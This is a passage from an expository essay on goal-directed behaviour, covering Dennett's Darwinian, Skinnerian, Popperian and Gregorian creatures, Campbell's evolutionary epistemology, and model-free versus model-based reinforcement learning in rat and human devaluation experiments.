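In his chapter of *Evolution "On Purpose"* (MIT Press, 2023), a volume on teleonomy, Okasha doubts that Mayr's definition is tenable. Because gene activity often depends on triggers in the environment, he regards the genome as a program controlling development and behavior only as a metaphor at best. He would rather look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the process. This approach suits a salmon's migration better than a tadpole's development, because it is controversial whether genes represent an adult body.

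If no shared inner feature is found, Okasha thinks we should conclude that the processes people call goal-directed aren't a natural kind, and that people may be projecting goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that, from a young age, humans see purpose where there is none. Okasha adds that a tadpole's metamorphosis, a salamander's regrown limb and a salmon's return need quite different explanations. This point isn't decisive, since a pendulum clock and a quartz watch also work differently and both keep time.

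In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama combine something like Mayr's emphasis on initiation with something like Nagel's emphasis on persistence. They hold that in genuinely teleological behavior, an action begins in relation to a goal, adjusts along the way, and ends for a reason connected with the goal, such as success or coherent abandonment. A ball rolling downhill fails the first and last conditions, because a hand starts it and it stops when it can roll no lower.

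An engineer would learn little from applying Mayr's categories to a homing robot, since she already knows that it has a program. Lee and McShea suggest that their measures could be used to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the AI researchers MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build a measure of their own by adapting a framework from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. Their measure is, roughly, how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal. It also measures goal-directedness by degree, and it doesn't depend on Mayr's distinction between law and program.

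By Mayr's distinction, a stone's fall has no goal and an embryo's development has one, but saying what the goal is can be harder. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink each day, and the philosopher Larry Wright took their goal to be steady light, because artificial lamps can move them. Okasha thinks natural selection more likely favored the behavior for a benefit that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators. The goal is also hard to identify for the bacteria in the channel, which were moving toward a chemical that they can't metabolize.

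None of this requires anything to want the end. Mayr deliberately kept "purpose" and "intention" out of his account of teleonomic processes and put behavior that stems from a mental representation of a goal in a separate category. Nagel saw no useful sense in which the genetic material in a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. Okasha points out that wanting can also occur without persistence, because people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it. Someone who gives up the piano after two lessons would score low on Lee and McShea's scale but may still have wanted to learn.

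## Dennett's four kinds of creature

Mayr explained a thrush's migration by a program that natural selection had built into the bird, with no contribution from the bird itself. Dennett starts from cases like this and adds creatures that do more to develop their own behavior. He attributes successful behavior in every case to generate-and-test, which means producing varied candidates and keeping those that pass a test. In his 1994 lecture he called the scheme the Tower of Generate-and-Test. Its four floors differ in what varies and in what does the testing.

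### The floors

Darwinian creatures are the lowest of Dennett's four kinds. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce varied organisms more or less blindly, and those with better designs survive and reproduce. Individuals keep the behavior they were born with.

Other organisms are adjustable, so events during their lives can change how they behave. Dennett notes that this alone gains them nothing, because an animal that tries various actions but cannot favor the ones that work is no better off than a relative with fixed behavior. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also have inborn reinforcers, which make them more likely to repeat what they have just done. They benefit only if their reinforcers happen to favor useful actions.

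Popperian creatures test possible actions internally and discard the worst ones before performing any. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, do the same with the help of things that others have designed, especially words.

| Creature | What varies | What does the testing | What survives the test |
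|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inherited designs | The outside world, by killing or sparing the organism | The genes of organisms that leave offspring |
| Skinnerian | Actions, performed one at a time | Inborn reinforcers | Actions that brought a reward |
| Popperian | Possible actions | An inner environment with information about the outer one | Options the animal may go on to perform |
| Gregorian | Possible actions and ideas, including other people's | An inner environment equipped with words and other tools | Actions, and also ideas and methods that others can take up |

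Suppose a pack of wild dogs rests under a fig tree all day, except around noon, when they go off to drink. Each Darwinian monkey inherits a feeding time. The dogs kill most of those that come in the morning or evening, and after many generations nearly all the monkeys feed at noon, though none of them has learned anything. A Skinnerian monkey tries the morning and then the evening, barely escaping both times. It then tries noon, gets figs, and goes at noon from then on. A Popperian monkey sees the dogs from a distance, works out that walking to the trunk would bring it within their reach, and crosses over from the branches of a neighboring tree. A person visiting for the first time learns from a villager that the dogs leave at noon, and she gets figs on her first try without having seen a dog.

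The Darwinian monkeys, the Skinnerian monkey and the person all turn up at noon, so an observer can't tell them apart until something changes. If the dogs' stream dries up and the dogs start leaving at dawn instead, the Darwinian monkeys will keep coming at noon until enough of them have died. The Skinnerian monkey will keep coming at noon until the dogs have chased it a few times, and it may die before it learns. The person may hear about the change before she sets out.

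Testing actions in advance can improve an animal's chance of success. Suppose there are ten ways to approach the tree, of which one gets the figs, three are fatal and six fail harmlessly. A Skinnerian monkey that tries them in random order will eat only if it tries the successful one before any of the fatal ones. Each of those four is equally likely to come first, so its chance of eating is 1 in 4. If an internal test rejects two of the fatal approaches and nothing else, the chance rises to 1 in 2. If the test rejects two of the ten at random, the chance stays at 1 in 4.

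### The Law of Effect and Campbell's shortcuts

The tower develops an argument from Dennett's *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1974). The Law of Effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated in 1905, holds that animals repeat actions that succeed and abandon those that don't. Dennett opened with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything". Valéry meant two parts of one person, where one makes up combinations and the other chooses among them, and he gave most of the credit to the chooser. But if the chooser picks good ideas because it is clever, we have assumed the cleverness we wanted to explain. Natural selection avoids this problem, since a cold winter can eliminate badly insulated animals without understanding anything. According to *Behaviourism and the inner environment* (Kerr, 2006), Dennett was already proposing in his 1974 paper that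 selection could also happen inside the creature.

Cziko, in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, finds a similar gap in Wolfgang Köhler's account of his work with chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. Köhler hung a banana out of reach, and almost all the chimps put a box under it and climbed up. One could stack four boxes. They would often pause, then carry out the whole solution without a break. Köhler called this insight and thought that the chimp had come to see the objects in a new relation. He later asked why brains tend to find the right new way of seeing things, and had no answer. Cziko suggests that the brain goes through a series of new ways of seeing things until it recognizes one that leads to the solution. This would fill the gap, although an observer can't tell from the pause what the animal is doing.

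The psychologist Donald Campbell had been working on the same idea since 1960, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* credits him with coining that term in 1974. He argued that all genuine gains in knowledge depend on blind variation and selective retention. Variations are blind when they are produced without knowing in advance which will work. He also argued that creatures acquire shortcuts that replace slow or dangerous trials with faster or safer ones.

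Cziko illustrates this with a blind man looking for the way out of a strange house. With only his hands, he has to feel along the walls and may fall down the stairs. With a long cane, he can find the stairs without falling. A device that turns distance into sound would let him search a whole room from one spot. He doesn't know where the door is in any of these cases, but his mistakes have less and less serious consequences.

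These shortcuts are nested. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* explains that a creature's retained knowledge can select among its new trials before the environment does, and that this inner selector is itself open to variation and selection. For example, natural selection favored monkeys' liking for sweet things because sweet foods tend to be nourishing, and the liking now selects among a monkey's actions. Dennett's reinforcers select among actions in the same way.

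Campbell's eleven-level hierarchy includes a level that Dennett's tower lacks, problem solving without memory, which Campbell placed between genetic adaptation and the levels that involve memory. Cziko's example is *E. coli*, which swims in random new directions, each a candidate solution. The bacterium generates and tests these directions within its own lifetime but doesn't learn from them, so Dennett's definitions put it on the lowest level, with creatures that try nothing. The tower also has no place for the kind of error correction a thermostat does, so it doesn't cover the first of the five questions.

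Dennett could have named his second kind of creature after Thorndike instead of Skinner. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, suspects that he chose Skinner because Skinner emphasized the parallel with evolution. In a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 52* (2024), Skinner says that Thorndike "came close" but had treated variations as trials and consequences as errors.

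Dennett and Campbell both claimed that generate-and-test lies behind every adaptive improvement. *Universal Selection Theory* raises the worry that this claim may be true by definition, in which case no evidence could count against it. Godfrey-Smith tests the claim with the example of a dog that salivates at a bell. The dog has learned that two events go together, without trying out several responses and keeping the best. One could reply that natural selection built the dog's capacity for conditioning, and Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection has a kind of overall primacy. But the claim would then cover only where learning mechanisms come from, not how each of them works.

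### The inner environment

A Popperian creature needs to find out how an action would go without performing it, so it has to have something inside it to test the action against. Dennett calls this an inner environment. It has to carry information about the outer one, as the brain of the woman catching her train did about the roads. The monkey that crosses from a neighboring tree has to carry the information that dogs bite but can't climb, and that a branch of a certain thickness will hold its weight.

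The inner environment can't be a small copy of the world. Dennett jokes that a copy of a hot stove in your head would have to burn the copy of your finger. He also requires a non-miraculous explanation of how the information got there. Some of the monkey's information could have come from natural selection and the rest from its own experience.

Dennett quotes the computer scientist John Holland on another advantage of an internal model, which lets a system not only avoid disasters but also make "stage-setting" moves that bring no benefit until a later move exploits them. Someone who carries a ladder to the fig tree at noon and hides it in the grass for the next day has gained nothing yet. She would have trouble learning this through reinforcement, because the reward comes a day and many other actions later.

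Plenty of impressive behavior doesn't require an inner environment of this kind. Dennett's favorite example is the beavers that plastered Wilsson's loudspeakers with mud. He explains that beavers hate the sound of running water and try whatever they can find to stop it. In a normal pond, the sound presumably comes from a leak in the dam, so a beaver that covers the source of the noise repairs its dam without needing any idea of a dam or a water level. A person looking after the same dam would see that the water wasn't falling and leave the loudspeaker alone.

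Dennett, who also sees this design in the weaverbird, calls it the "Need to Know" principle, after the rule in espionage. He contrasts it with a commando team, whose members all know the whole plan so that they can improvise when something goes wrong. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) describes cases like the beaver's as "competence without comprehension". He recommends assuming that an animal, even a chimpanzee, lacks human-level comprehension until there is evidence otherwise.

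The loudspeaker experiment shows what triggers one routine, but not that beavers never test an option internally. Dennett applies his contrast to particular control problems, so a brain could solve one problem by routine and another by foresight. He thinks that once a species has a special-purpose routine, evolution can't easily remove it, but can adjust it slightly or add a new layer of control that overrides it. He expects language to make the most difference in these upper layers.

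### Scissors and words

Dennett takes his account of tools from Gregory, whose example is a pair of scissors. Scissors take intelligence to design, and they give some to whoever uses them. A child with scissors can cut out a neat circle that she couldn't have torn, without knowing why the blades cross at a pivot. Gregory called what the tool contributes "potential intelligence". Dennett adds that the better designed a tool is, the more information went into making it and the more it does for its user. Some wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while others live among termites and don't eat them. A chimpanzee's diet can therefore depend on whether its group knows the technique.

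Gregory also counted words as tools. According to Dennett, people can use them to remind themselves and urge themselves on, which keeps a long train of thought from wandering. Words also let a person examine a past event at leisure, much as high-speed photography let scientists study movements too fast to see. The visitor to the fig tree can doubt the sentence "the dogs leave at noon", ask the villager how he knows, and pass it on with a correction. The Skinnerian monkey has no such sentence to examine, although being chased changes what it tends to do next. Dennett puts science at the top of the tower, as a deliberate form of generate-and-test in which people make their mistakes in public so that others can help correct them.

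The strongest evidence Dennett considers against this view is the psychologist Merlin Donald's account of Brother John, a French Canadian monk whose epileptic seizures removed his language, including his inner speech, for minutes or hours. During the seizures he could still assess events, learn, and operate a tape recorder. Dennett answers that Brother John had acquired such skills with the help of language, so his abilities during a seizure don't show what someone who never had language could do.

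Donald also appealed to Deaf people who grew up without language. Dennett replies that their brains may still carry indirect products of the language their ancestors spoke. This reply is weaker, because all living humans have ancestors who spoke, so no human case could count against him. But he does propose an experiment in which a researcher shows a chimpanzee once that a door opens if you stamp three times, turn in a circle and push two buttons together, then tests whether it can come close to repeating the sequence. Failure would fit his view that words help a creature use what it has stored, but it couldn't show that language explains why humans succeed.

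### How much a Popperian has to do

In 1994, Dennett wrote that humans can preselect their actions and that we are "probably not alone". According to Godfrey-Smith, he used a much weaker criterion in other discussions, where an animal counted as Popperian if it used information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviors it tried. Fish and many other animals meet this criterion.

Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning also passes Dennett's test for a Popperian creature. Suppose a monkey has learned that barking comes before dogs. When it hears barking near the fig tree, it keeps away. The learned association has filtered out a dangerous trial, but the monkey hasn't worked out what would happen if it walked to the trunk. Godfrey-Smith argues that a Popperian creature must have something inside it that assesses the consequences of possible actions. Without that, the animal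 hasn't internalized the testing, and the Popperian floor no longer has the variation and selection that unite the tower.

Godfrey-Smith shows how demanding this is with an example from the psychologist Alex Taylor. Wind shakes a branch, and fruit falls. An animal capable only of classical conditioning may learn to look for fruit when the wind blows. A Skinnerian animal can learn to shake branches, but only after it has happened to shake one. A creature that understands that the shaking made the fruit fall can shake the branch without having done so before. Taylor and his colleagues tested New Caledonian crows on a puzzle box that offered a similar shortcut. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but didn't find the shortcut, while two-year-old children did. Failure on one box is weak evidence about crows in general. Godfrey-Smith thinks that understanding causes leads naturally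 to Popperian testing, and that it isn't clear whether any animal besides humans does such testing, although some mammals and birds might.

Dennett's 2018 reply to Clatterbuck also bears on Godfrey-Smith's objection. Dennett agreed with Clatterbuck that he had never explained how evolution could get from one floor to the next, and he sketched some intermediate creatures. One is a rat that shows the Garcia effect, learning from a single bad experience to avoid a food that made it ill. Most learning takes more trials, but rats learn to link a food's smell or taste with sickness very easily. Dennett asks whether this makes the rat Popperian, since one could say that it has an internal model that updates quickly. He decides that the mechanism is a crude substitute for a model, because it is easy to trick. A rat that ate something harmless and then fell ill for another reason would presumably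 avoid the harmless food.

Dennett also suggests that rudimentary Popperian creatures rank their options by the feelings those options arouse. An option may "smell" good or bad before the animal tries it. He thinks people do this too, and mentions thinkers who shy away from any hypothesis that seems teleological before considering it.

Dennett treats the Garcia rat as falling short of the full Popperian kind, so he gives up the very low bar. Ranking options by feelings is harder to classify. If a monkey thinks of two ways to reach the figs and one fills it with dread, the dread selects between them before the monkey acts, so the monkey both generates and tests. But the dread comes from past experience, so it is little help in judging an approach unlike anything the monkey has met, such as shaking a branch for the first time. An animal that works out consequences can judge that approach too.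 The stricter bar of working out consequences is more useful because it separates Popperian creatures from those that only carry forward the results of earlier trials and pairings.

Dennett reminded Clatterbuck that all four creatures are "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". He caricatures the Skinnerian creature as a lazy person who knows better but tries everything anyway, and the Popperian creature as a wise person who builds a model and tests it first. Real creatures of both kinds lack the understanding that these caricatures suggest. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a rat fits neither description, but it doesn't answer Godfrey-Smith's question about which feature the Popperian caricature exaggerates.

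### Nested or exclusive floors

Godfrey-Smith points out that the four kinds could be nested, so that a Skinnerian creature is also Darwinian, or exclusive, so that an animal that learns from reward is no longer Darwinian. He thinks Dennett mostly wrote as if they were exclusive, but he prefers to nest them. The 1994 lecture supports nesting, because Dennett calls Skinnerian creatures a "subset of Darwinian creatures" and Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset". He also writes of "mere" Popperian creatures, meaning those that are not also Gregorian.

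If the floors are nested, a person occupies all of them. She blinks by an inherited response when dust flies at her face. She avoids a café where she once got food poisoning, chooses her route to work by imagining the traffic, and files her taxes using arithmetic that other people invented. Placing her on a single floor can therefore only mean naming the highest one she ever reaches. To classify a particular act, we have to find out what process produced it.

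Dennett's definitions don't guarantee nesting. They allow for an animal that tests its options against an inherited inner environment but never learns from reward. Godfrey-Smith finds that nesting probably holds at the lower levels, since every animal known to learn from rewards also seems capable of classical conditioning. Above the Skinnerian level, he draws paths that branch and rejoin. For example, tortoises can imitate, which is a way of using what others have learned, but nobody has shown that they test options internally.

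### Ways of adapting, and wanting

The monkeys and the visitor all want the same figs. Moving up the tower changes how a creature acquires a way to get them, but not necessarily its goal. Dennett's scheme therefore ranks ways of becoming adapted, and two creatures at the same level can have quite different purposes.

It might still tell us something about wanting, since the working definition depends partly on what a creature takes to be true. A Darwinian monkey that feeds at noon because its ancestors did needn't take anything to be true about the dogs. A Skinnerian monkey has learned to go to the tree at noon, but it could have learned this without recording that the trip leads to figs. It might then keep going after figs had started to make it sick. A Popperian monkey that meets Godfrey-Smith's bar comes much closer to wanting. Its inner environment supplies what it takes to be true, and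 its assessor needs some standard for telling good outcomes from bad ones.

This standard could be out of date, however. An assessor might keep rating figs highly for a monkey that had just eaten its fill, and neither Dennett's description nor Godfrey-Smith's rules this out. So even a strict Popperian might fail the third of the five questions by continuing to seek an outcome that has lost its value.

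The beavers show that we can't tell whether an animal wants something from the floor its behavior belongs to. Their response to running water seems to be an inherited routine, which would put it on the ground floor. Yet Dennett says they hate the sound and look frantically for relief. If that description is right, beavers want quiet, not a dam, when they pile up mud. Dennett also did not reserve wanting for the higher floors. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) discusses Dennett's willingness to say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 65 degrees, which fits his view that minds come in degrees.

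Gregorian creatures are best equipped to question their own goals, because they can put a goal into words and argue about it. But Dennett describes them using words to find and correct their mistakes. A villager could use all these tools to keep finding better ways past the dogs without ever asking whether the figs were worth the trouble.

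## Habit and goal-directed action

The Skinnerian monkey learned from reward when to visit the fig tree, and the Popperian monkey works out consequences beforehand, but both may eat the same figs at the same hour. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward, have expressed the two methods as short formulas. The formulas predict different behavior when the food an animal has been working for turns bad, a case that Dennett's description leaves open.

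### Stored and computed values

In model-free control, an animal chooses by stored values that it has learned from past reward. It keeps a number Q(a) for each act a and adjusts that number every time it performs the act:

new Q(a) = Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward that followed, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result can move the stored value. The reward prediction error, r − Q(a), is the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) traces the idea that dopamine signals such errors to work from 1997.

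If a rat gets a pellet worth 1 for every press of a lever, and α is 0.1, its Q for pressing climbs from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and reaches 0.99 after 44 presses. This number contains no information about what the rat was working for, because sugar water worth 1 would have produced the same value.

In model-based control, the animal uses an internal model to work out what an act would lead to and what that is worth at present:

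V(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given a) × u(o)

P(o given a) is the probability that act a brings about outcome o, and u(o) is the outcome's current value to the animal. If every press brings a pellet worth 1, pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. Both rats therefore arrive at a value of about 1, and both press.

Suppose an experimenter makes the pellets nauseating while the rats are away from the lever, so that a pellet is worth −1. The model-based rat computes the value of pressing as 1 × (−1) = −1, which is less than the 0 for not pressing, so it stops immediately. The model-free rat hasn't pressed since the pellets became nauseating, so its Q is still 1 and it keeps pressing. If no pellets arrive during the test, r is 0 and each press multiplies Q by 0.9. After ten presses Q is 0.35, still higher than the 0 for not pressing.

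Devaluation tests withhold the food because, if pellets arrived, r would be −1 and the model-free rat's Q would drop below zero on the seventh press. Without pellets, Q shrinks by the same factor in a rat whose food is still good, so a decline in pressing is not by itself evidence of goal-directed action. The evidence is the difference in pressing between animals with devalued food and those without.

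Using stored values takes little computation. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* compares them to a look-up table, which an animal can consult quickly but has to correct bit by bit when the world changes. The computation needed to work out consequences grows quickly with the number of choices. A rat facing ten successive choices between two options would have 1,024 sequences to consider.

### Rats and bad food

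Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. Further tests, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

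The free food ruled out the simpler explanation that the box merely reminded the rats of something that had made them sick. In one of the two experiments, the foods alternated within each session, so the rats received both in the same box. If the box had only been a reminder, both groups should have been equally reluctant to press. However, the rats had earned only one of the foods by pressing.

Adams then compared rats with short and long training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarizes later research as showing that rats with long training keep pressing for a food that has lost its value, as Manusky and colleagues' mice did. Psychologists explain such a habit by supposing that the surroundings have come to trigger the response directly.

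How much training it takes to form a habit depends on how the task is set up. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the box, and the 13 rats became insensitive to devaluation somewhere between the first session and the sixth. By contrast, rats that can choose between two responses while learning remain goal-directed even after long training. Habits also form more readily when food becomes available at intervals, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when it comes after a certain number of presses.

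Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found a stranger pattern in rats tested after 2, 8 or 16 days of training, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less after filling up on the food they had worked for. Pressing was therefore insensitive to the food's value at first, then became goal-directed, and then became a habit. If the third of the five questions marks a rung, the rats' pressing reached that rung and fell below it again within about two weeks.

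Different actions by the same animal can also be controlled in different ways. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever for a reward that had become unpleasant. But their licking and their checks for the reward remained sensitive to its value, so lever pressing alone would have wrongly suggested that the mice hadn't registered the change.

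### Overtraining people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of long training in humans. Volunteers learned to press keys for snacks, ate as much as they liked of one snack, and then could press again. People with three days of training were less sensitive to that snack's reduced appeal than people with one day. The study had 31 participants, and for years it was the only demonstration of the effect in humans.

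De Wit and colleagues made five attempts to produce habits by overtraining, and the last two copied Tricomi's procedure closely.

| What people did | Number of people | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
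| Pressed keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | People ate their fill of one snack |

Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percent on average, while responses for the other wrist fell by 2 percent. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the most heavily trained group was, if anything, more sensitive than the middle group.

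De Wit and colleagues did not conclude that people don't form habits. Their participants kept responding somewhat for devalued outcomes, especially in the snack experiments. One diary study suggests that a new habit takes 66 days on average to form, far longer than three days in a laboratory. Tricomi's volunteers also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. The experimenters told them only on the first day that they needn't press for unwanted snacks. Those trained for one day took the test that same day, whereas the others took it two days later, so forgetting this instruction could partly explain the original result.

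Researchers have since had more success inducing habits in people. The phone game in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* produced more habitual behavior after longer training. More engaged players got more practice and more rewards, yet they were more likely to remain goal-directed, which would be surprising if repetition alone made habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that makes people's responses inflexible within about an hour. The study excluded roughly half the participants in one version of the task and 30 percent in the next, and nobody has yet compared the task's results with people's everyday habits.

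Some apparent habits in people may not be habits. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that de Wit had used in earlier work and found that people still knew which outcomes their responses led to. That knowledge could have guided the responses that looked automatic.

### Belief and desire

Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed two criteria for calling an animal's act intentional. The belief criterion requires that the act depend on the animal's knowledge that the act causes the outcome. The desire criterion requires that it depend on how much the animal currently values that outcome. These are essentially the two conditions in the usual definition of goal-directed action, so an act that passes the devaluation test meets both.

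Experimenters can test the belief criterion separately by breaking the link between act and outcome. If pellets start to arrive just as often when the rat doesn't press the lever, a rat that acts on what it knows about pressing should press less, even though the pellets are as good as before.

The desire criterion also involves learning. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* replicated a finding that rats trained while hungry pressed just as much for food pellets when they weren't hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state and so had a chance to learn what the pellets were worth to them then. In the model-based formula, u(pellet) is therefore a stored quantity that can be out of date, and a rat's desire for pellets doesn't depend only on its current hunger. So a rat can pass a devaluation test without being able to foresee how it will value food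 tomorrow.

Passing both criteria is stronger evidence of wanting than learning from reward is. On the working definition, a want has an outcome and works together with what the creature takes to be true. Once pellets have raised Q in the model-free rat, nothing in the rat refers to pellets. It is therefore hard to say what outcome its pressing is for, and it keeps pressing for something it would refuse to eat. A rat that passes has never pressed the lever and received a bad pellet, so it has to combine two things it learned on different occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. Janet combines her desire for a mango with a belief about the fridge in the same way.

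Passing the test is not conclusive evidence that an animal wants the reward, because a spreadsheet could do the same calculation. With P and u in two cells, changing u from 1 to −1 would flip the value of pressing, but few people would say that the spreadsheet wanted pellets. Failing the test doesn't show that an animal wants nothing, either, because the overtrained mice that kept pressing still treated the reward as less valuable when they licked and checked for it.

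### Two choices in a row

A devaluation test usually gives one result per animal. Researchers use a game called the two-step task to see both kinds of control in the same person over many choices. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, explain the idea with a student who goes to the campus cafeteria for lunch and finds a stand giving out delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a model-free student returns to the cafeteria because going there worked out well, while a model-based student goes to the café.

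In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people each play 201 rounds of a game. In each round, a player chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character usually led to a different colored screen, but 30 percent of the time it led to the other character's screen. There the player chose between two more options, each of which might pay money. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

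Rounds with an unusual transition separate the two strategies. Suppose that character A usually leads to green and B usually leads to pink, and that all the options have a value of 0.5. A player picks A, lands on pink by chance, and wins. With a reward of 1 and α at 0.1, a model-free learner that credits the first choice with the final reward raises Q(A) to 0.55 and leaves Q(B) at 0.5, so it leans toward A. A model-based learner raises the value of the winning option on the pink screen to 0.55 and then works out the value of each character:

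V(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515

V(B) = 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.535

It leans toward B, the character it didn't choose, because B is the better way back to pink.

The players' choices showed both kinds of learning. The players were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a reward, as model-free learning predicts, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixes the two kinds of value, and the median weights were 61 percent model-free and 39 percent model-based. The measure of planning was positive in only 10 of the 17 players.

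Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, reflected both model-based and model-free value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. They had expected it to follow model-free prediction errors alone, and the result counts against the idea of a separate model-free learner in that part of the brain.

Later studies have found similar mixtures. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder showed both signatures, and the severity of the disorder had no detectable relation to the balance between them. But the percentages aren't fixed properties of a person. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that the original game gave players little incentive to plan, and that a newer version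 rewards planning more. Experimenters have also changed the game's odds and length. The version in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* uses 80 percent transitions, 500 rounds, and options that can lose points as well as win them.

Planning needn't be slow and effortful, either. A mentally demanding second task usually impairs model-based choice, but Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) found in two studies that it no longer did so once people had practiced the game (*Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*). Practice can therefore make an act automatic without making it insensitive to consequences, so ranking behavior by how much thought it seems to take would misplace these players' choices in the hierarchy.

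### The case against two systems

Collins and Cockburn argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on the contrast between model-free and model-based control. Each kind of control has several components, and an experiment that makes someone "more model-based" may have affected any one of them. A model-based learner needs to identify a goal, search its model for a way to reach it, and carry out the plan. If it uses the wrong model, forgets to update the goal or makes a mistake while planning, it will fail a devaluation test just as a model-free learner does. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse on such tests, and de Wit and colleagues suspect that this may reflect weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits.

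Habit also corresponds poorly to model-free control. If habits came from the stored values of model-free control, people who rely more on those values in the two-step task should do worse on devaluation tests. In three studies that De Wit and colleagues cite, people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free learning was unrelated to performance on the devaluation test. An exploratory analysis in the phone-game study even linked model-free learning to goal-directed behavior and found no link for model-based learning.

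Habits may be sequences of movements that run as a unit, a possibility that *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises for the two-step task. A player who wins after pressing "left, then right" may repeat the whole pair. The first press then seems to be driven by a stored value, although the player chose the whole sequence. *Hierarchical Action Control* develops a related account in which goal-directed evaluation selects a sequence and habit carries it out.

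Model-free learning can also look like planning. A player of the two-step task who never learns which character leads where can still remember which color she saw last and whether she won, and store separate values for the characters in each of these situations. After many rounds, she will have found that B wins more often than A following a win on pink. So when A leads to pink by chance and she wins, she switches to B, as a planner would, but she does it by looking up stored values. Collins and Cockburn list several such ways that memory added to model-free learning can mimic planning. Some newer versions of the task make this harder by changing the transitions during the game, so that the stored values go out of date each time.

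Two algorithms from computer science fall between the formulas. The first, the successor representation, stores how often each act eventually leads to each outcome, but not the steps in between. To value an act, the learner multiplies those frequencies by the current values of the outcomes. In the lever example, pressing always leads to a pellet, so when the pellet's value drops to −1, so does the value of pressing. A rat that learned this way would pass the devaluation test.

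A rat that relies on a successor representation would fail a different test. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door to a corridor that leads to a food box. The experimenter then puts the rat straight into the corridor, where it finds that the corridor now leads to an empty box. A model-based rat can combine the two steps and stop pressing. The rat with a successor representation has stored only that pressing eventually leads to food, and it has not pressed since the change, so it keeps pressing until it has made the trip from the lever to the empty box.

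The other algorithm is Dyna, in which a learner rehearses with an internal model and uses the rehearsals to train its stored values. *Hierarchical Action Control* compares this to consolidation. Suppose that after the pellets have become nauseating, a Dyna rat in its home cage replays pressing the lever. Each imagined press brings an imagined pellet worth −1, so its Q falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.62, and drops below zero on the seventh replay. When the rat next meets the lever, it won't press, even though it calculates nothing at that moment. After only three replays, Q would be 0.46 and the rat would press.

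Collins and Cockburn's criticism weakens the claim that animals have two systems, one on each side of a rung. It weakens the devaluation test less, because the test measures whether an act depends on the current value of its outcome, whichever algorithm produces that dependence. The two criteria also require this dependence. A rat with a successor representation meets both when it presses the lever, since its pressing depends on what pressing leads to and on the current value of that outcome, even if the rat does not know the route to it.

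The Dyna rat is harder to classify because its pressing reflects the value the pellets had when it last rehearsed. Whether it meets the desire criterion therefore depends on how much time it has had to rehearse since that value changed. An experimenter could test for rehearsal by offering the lever to some rats immediately after the pellets lose their value and to others after several hours of rest. If pressing fell only in the rested rats, rehearsal would be a likely explanation, whereas a rat that works out consequences when it reaches the lever should stop in either case.

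## Anticipation and foresight

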